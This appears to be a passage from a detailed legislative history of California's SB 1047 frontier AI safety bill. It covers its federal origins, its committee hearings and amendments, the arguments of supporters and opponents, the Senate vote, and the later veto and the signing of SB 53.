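The new text provided for weaker inspection than the 2023 intent bill. The Frontier Model Division could only read what developers sent it and advise the Attorney General, and the bill left audits to the developers. It also left out the intent bill's checks on models during training, although a model might acquire a dangerous ability before training was complete.

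Liability is harder to compare. SB 1047 gave injured people no new right to sue, but it left their existing rights under other laws intact. The Frontier Model Division would draft model jury instructions for such cases that considered how rigorous the developer's protocol was and whether the developer had followed it. The bill also partly settled whether liability would fall on companies or their staff, a question Wiener had left open in September. Developers would face the fines, but individuals who signed false certificates could be charged with perjury.

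### President Biden's order and the companies' promises

The figure of 10^26 came from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. Biden was still working on the order when Wiener published the outline, according to GovTech's *AI Bill Could Create State Agency to Regulate the Tech*. Wiener told KQED that SB 1047 drew heavily on the order.

The executive order required companies developing models above the threshold to report regularly to the federal government. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) explained that the order did not otherwise regulate private industry directly, apart from potential national security matters. It mostly told federal agencies to write standards and guidance and to use the powers they already had. SB 1047 used the same threshold to require testing, security measures and, in some cases, that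 developers not release a model at all. The bill went considerably further than federal policy, although the shared threshold made it look like a continuation.

Wiener's office also presented the bill as a way to turn the industry's existing promises, such as the 2023 White House pledges, into legal duties. The launch release noted that several large Californian developers had made voluntary commitments, including cybersecurity protections and safety evaluations, both of which the bill would have required. This was a strong argument because a company that had promised to take a precaution could not easily claim it was impossible. But a company can interpret or abandon its own promise, whereas under the bill it would have risked fines and court orders for doing the same with a legal duty.

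The release called Congress "paralyzed" and the future of Biden's order uncertain. Eric He also reported that the order faced an opposition campaign and that federal legislation that could have made it law had stalled. The timing of the announcement still helped Wiener present California as a partner to the federal government. On February 8, NIST launched the US AI Safety Institute Consortium to develop ways to measure and evaluate AI, and Wiener's office promised that SB 1047 would help write the consortium's best practices into law. The bill did draw on federal work, including NIST's guidance in its covered guidance and counting risks identified by the federal AI Safety Institute as foreseeable.

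### Safety and innovation

The release paired safety with economic growth throughout. It described AI's potential in medicine, climate science and wildfire forecasting before its dangers, and argued that people would adopt the technology more readily if they could trust it. It also cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted their field to prioritize safety more.

According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, training a model above the threshold would cost more than $100 million, and the bill created "no new obligations for startups or business customers of AI products". In 2024 this was nearly true, because few startups could spend that much on one model. But the threshold depended on the model, not the company's size, so a startup with enough money would have been covered. As training became more efficient, the rules would also have covered cheaper models that matched the performance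 of a 10^26 model from 2024. The bill would have affected business customers indirectly, through the identity checks on large cloud users and the safety conditions that developers had to set for companies building on their models.

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction. Both had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Hinton called SB 1047 "very sensible" and said that the risks needed "legislation with real teeth". Bengio considered it practical and a major step toward the requirements he had been recommending to legislators, which suggests that he would have gone further. Their support was good evidence that fear of severe harm from AI extended beyond activists. It was weaker evidence that the bill would work as drafted, because neither man discussed the positive safety determination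 or any other specific duty in his statement.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the US military's joint AI centre, said that the bill continued where Biden's order had stopped. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, emphasised the danger of an adversary stealing a powerful model. Eric Ries, author of *The Lean Startup*, wanted basic precautions from "massive labs" without a burden on smaller companies. As with SB 294, the release contained no endorsement from a company building frontier models.

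## Through the Senate: committees, amendments and the vote of May 21

SB 1047 went through the Senate in just under fifteen weeks. According to the action history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the Judiciary Committee approved it 9–0 on April 2, the Governmental Organization Committee 11–0 on April 23 and the Appropriations Committee 5–0 on May 16. The full Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21.

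The text changed five times in the Senate. Wiener made the first changes on March 20, before any hearing. They included the protection for good-faith errors and the exception that let cluster operators offer universities cheaper access. The changes of April 8 and April 16 addressed concerns in the Judiciary Committee. More changes followed on April 30 and May 16.

### Supporters and opponents

By the first hearing, 41 organisations, including the three co-sponsors, had told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that they supported the bill, and nine that they opposed it. The supporters included AI safety research groups such as Redwood Research, student societies at Harvard and MIT, and many small technology firms and investors. The committee described them as "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", but its list includes only one union body, a district council of iron workers.

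All nine opponents were business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are on neither list. But Wiener told the committee that Google, Meta and Amazon were members of Chamber of Progress, so some large companies were represented indirectly. All three had also made the White House pledges, and leaving the argument to an association meant they did not have to explain publicly why they would resist similar duties in law.

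### Objections and answers

A coalition led by CalChamber argued that developers could not comply with the bill, because they would have to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had made a positive safety determination. The committee answered that a developer only had to determine whether it could make a positive safety determination, and that if it could not, it could still train the model under the required protections. The wording of the bill supports the committee. Yet the day after the hearing, CalChamber (2024) still told its readers that developers would have to make the determination before training.

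The coalition also argued that the threshold of 10^26 operations would be obsolete within a year and that size was a poor guide to risk, because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. On the first point, the committee noted that the bill also covered models with similar performance, but it found that rule unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to clarify the rule.

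The committee did not really answer the second point, and Wiener later gave an example that supported the coalition. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), he told senators that an AI model had generated tens of thousands of new toxins in 2022. By his own account, no existing model met the bill's threshold, so the bill would not have covered the toxin model.

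The coalition had more success with its complaint about "covered guidance", the standards and best practices that developers would have to follow. It said that nobody could tell which practices or organisations would count. The committee explained that Wiener had deliberately left the term open because the field was still changing, but it agreed that the language was "arguably overly vague". The committee was similarly worried about the word "reasonable", which appeared in many of the bill's definitions and standards.

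The coalition wanted the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its work before California set any rules, and it warned against a patchwork of state laws. Wiener replied at the hearings that Congress had passed no law on social media or data privacy, even though both parties supported doing so, and that Congress could override a state law at any time. He also warned that a president could revoke an executive order "in a heartbeat". President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

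Chamber of Progress went further than the coalition and called the dangers "speculative fiction" with "no basis in reality". The committee contrasted this with the 2023 statement on extinction, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed. It is hard to call a fear baseless when the people building the systems share it, although their signatures do not prove that the danger is real. At the hearing, Chamber of Progress's own witness was milder and said the bill raised "legitimate concerns".

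The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but considered it too weak. It asked for audits by the state or by independent firms, and for limits on private donations to CalCompute because it feared that donations would give large technology companies influence over the project. It also wanted Wiener to drop the $500 million damage minimum for cyberattacks and for crimes by a model acting on its own. A developer could hardly tell from early tests how much damage a model might do, and the institute thought that any model able to help attack critical infrastructure needed safeguards. Wiener told the committee that the amount was open to debate, but he kept it.

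### The Judiciary hearing

Thomas Umberg, the committee's chair, called SB 1047 one of the most important bills of the year and said that California's decision would set a standard for the country. The transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) shows that he allowed each side two main witnesses, with two minutes each.

Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old leader of Encode Justice, said that society had failed to control social media and that her generation would inherit whatever AI companies built next. Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund stressed how fast AI was progressing, recalling that OpenAI's models had struggled to count to ten four years earlier. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber objected that a developer could be liable even when an outsider had broken through a model's safeguards. She also argued that the bill could stop Californian companies from building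 the AI needed to defend against dangerous models made elsewhere. The witness for Chamber of Progress wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the developers of models.

Senators who voted for the bill asked the most probing questions. Dave Min, who had a background in banking, doubted that California could hire regulators good enough for the job. He noted that federal bank regulators were better paid than the state's, and that nobody had been pleased with how the state handled the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. He also feared that companies would treat compliance as a formality, then cite California's law as a reason for Congress to do nothing. Wiener replied that the bill was far less intrusive than bank regulation because it required no licence or advance approval.

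This answered only part of Min's concern. The Frontier Model Division would not approve models, but someone in state government still had to understand the developers' test results well enough to notice a bad one. Min urged Wiener to cut the bill down to what the state could do well.

Roger Niello, a Republican, said that California could not prevent the harms if the other 49 states and the rest of the world did nothing. He said he could not yet support the bill, but respected the effort and would not oppose it. Aisha Wahab, who had worked in technology, called the bill a needed starting point. María Elena Durazo asked for much more attention to equity, pointing out that millions of Californians still lacked a basic internet connection. Wiener offered CalCompute and the pricing rules as a partial answer.

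The committee also argued about who would benefit from the bill. Chamber of Progress claimed that it protected the largest companies by treating "derivative" models, those built from existing ones, more favourably than new models. Wiener found it odd that an association representing those companies was complaining that the bill favoured them. The opponents also disagreed with each other, since the CalChamber coalition complained that the bill was too harsh on customers who adapted existing models.

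When Umberg asked for an explanation, the Chamber of Progress witness added the better argument that computing power would keep getting cheaper, so within a few years new companies might cross a threshold that only the largest companies could reach in 2024. Umberg called this a legitimate concern and asked the opponents for wording to fix it. Wiener said he fundamentally disagreed and would make no amendments on that basis.

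Umberg said at the hearing that he had received only two letters against the bill but "a bazillion phone calls". He had to leave before the vote, and the members kept the roll open for him. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), two members did not vote. One was Scott Wilk, the Republican vice-chair, who later said he had abstained because the subject was over his head. The other was almost certainly Niello.

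### The April amendments and the second committee

The April 8 amendments, which Wiener had accepted at the hearing, removed the stray words "in 2024" from the computation threshold, made the definition of artificial intelligence consistent with other bills, and added co-authors. By May the bill listed four legislators as authors or co-authors, all Democrats.

Umberg had also questioned Wiener closely about the legal drafting, and most of the April 16 changes were made in response to that exchange. Wiener described the changes to the Governmental Organization Committee a week later.

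| Umberg's concern on April 2 | Change Wiener described on April 23 |
|---|---|
| "Covered guidance" was vague | A clearer definition |
| The computation threshold would soon be out of date | Guidance from the Frontier Model Division on which models the bill covered |
| The protection for good-faith errors seemed to conflict with the rule on unreasonable determinations | A clearer relationship between the two |
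| A company 1% at fault might have to pay all the damages | Deletion of the clause on joint and several liability |
| Jury instructions were normally the job of the Judicial Council, not a state agency | A clearer role for the council |
| The bill did not mention punitive damages | Punitive damages available in the Attorney General's suits |
| The Attorney General needed "reasonable cause" to sue, a term with no definition | None mentioned |
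| The state could not put everything into effect by January 1, 2025 | None mentioned |

Wiener also strengthened the process for whistleblowers, clarified what counted as a safety incident, and replaced the term "positive safety determination" with "limited duty exemption." The new name was more accurate, because a developer that could rule out hazardous capabilities was exempt from most of the bill's duties.

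Wiener also deleted the clause on joint and several liability, which lets an injured party collect the full damages from any one of the companies at fault. Umberg feared that an American firm with a tiny share of the blame would have to pay for a foreign firm that the court could not reach. That could still have happened without the clause, since Wiener told the second committee that existing law already provided for such liability and that he wanted it to apply.

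At the April 23 hearing, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action argued for CalCompute, saying that Meta planned to buy 350,000 specialised AI chips while Stanford's main AI research lab had 68. Sunny Gandhi spoke for Encode Justice. Wiener said that Imbue, an AI startup that the bill would cover, had written in unqualified support. Ben Golombek of CalChamber repeated the group's objections on behalf of its nearly 15,000 members, many of them small businesses.

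Bob Archuleta asked whether developers were taking security seriously enough. Wiener said that some already ran the kinds of tests the bill required, and that he wanted all of them to do so. He added that no law could reduce the risk to zero.

Wilk, who was also vice-chair of this committee, had been reading about AI since his abstention. He now promised to vote yes, saying, "I really would rather err on the side of safety than innovation". Bill Dodd, the chair, praised the amendments and recommended approval. Five members missed the vote.

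### Appropriations and the open-source critics

On May 6 the California Senate Appropriations Committee placed SB 1047 on its suspense file, where it holds costly bills until it decides on them all in one rapid session. Many bills fail there without debate. The committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024) covers 341 Senate bills for May 16. That day the committee held back two of Wiener's other bills, on drug tests and psychedelic therapy, and an AI bill by Angelique Ashby.

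SB 1047 survived with amendments, probably in part because CalCompute would be left to a later budget and fees from developers would pay for the Frontier Model Division. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) lists five Democrats, including Ashby, in favour and two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, as not voting.

Wiener had amended the bill on April 30, before this committee took it up, and the committee made its own changes on May 16. Neither set of amendments seems to have altered the core of the bill, because he described the same safety tests and public computing cluster to the full Senate on May 21 as he had in April.

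Criticism from open-source developers and startups grew in the weeks before the floor vote. The bill required developers to have a way to shut down every copy of a covered model and to take precautions against misuse of modified versions. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies or stop people from removing their safeguards. Read strictly, the requirements could have made it impossible to offer a covered model for download.

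CalChamber had raised concerns about the bill's effect on open-source development at both policy hearings. Wiener's main answer was the proposed advisory body on open-source AI, which could recommend better rules later but could not exempt developers from the bill's duties. His reply about startups was stronger, because few of them could afford to train a covered model. Startups were divided on the bill, and several had endorsed it.

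On May 20, the day before the vote, Wiener published his open letter to the AI community, explaining the bill to its critics. He addressed them again on the Senate floor.

### The floor vote

The Senate reached SB 1047 in the evening, after a dinner break. Members had already dealt with 75 bills that day and planned to finish 110, according to CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2024). Wiener spoke for a few minutes and mentioned a new supporter, the Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce, which had taken the opposite side from CalChamber. He also said he had received feedback from open-source developers and startups, and would keep working on the bill in the Assembly so that it affected "only the truly largest and most powerful models".

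No other senator asked to speak. The next bill, on plastic grocery bags, drew comments or questions from three senators besides its author.

The presiding officer announced 32 votes in favour and one against, so seven of the 40 senators did not vote. The transcript does not name the opponent or the seven. In the committees, Republicans with doubts had abstained rather than voting no, and some of the seven may have done the same.

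The margin is weak evidence that senators had examined the bill and liked it. Min and Wilk, who both voted for it in committee, admitted that they did not fully understand the technology, and Umberg had let it through as "a work in progress". A yes vote in May let the bill advance while Wiener kept negotiating. When the final version returned to the Senate in August, the vote was 30–9, although Wiener had weakened the bill since May.

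In the Assembly, Wiener limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. A Board of Frontier Models replaced the planned Frontier Model Division, and a state agency would update the definition of a covered model each year, much as Umberg had suggested. The final text also required yearly outside audits from 2026, as the Future of Life Institute had wanted. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His main reason was similar to the coalition's objection in April, that the bill regulated models by their size and cost although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, safety incident reporting, whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute. It requires the largest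 developers to publish their safety policies and follow them, but leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the compulsory audits, the shutdown duty and the checks on cloud customers.
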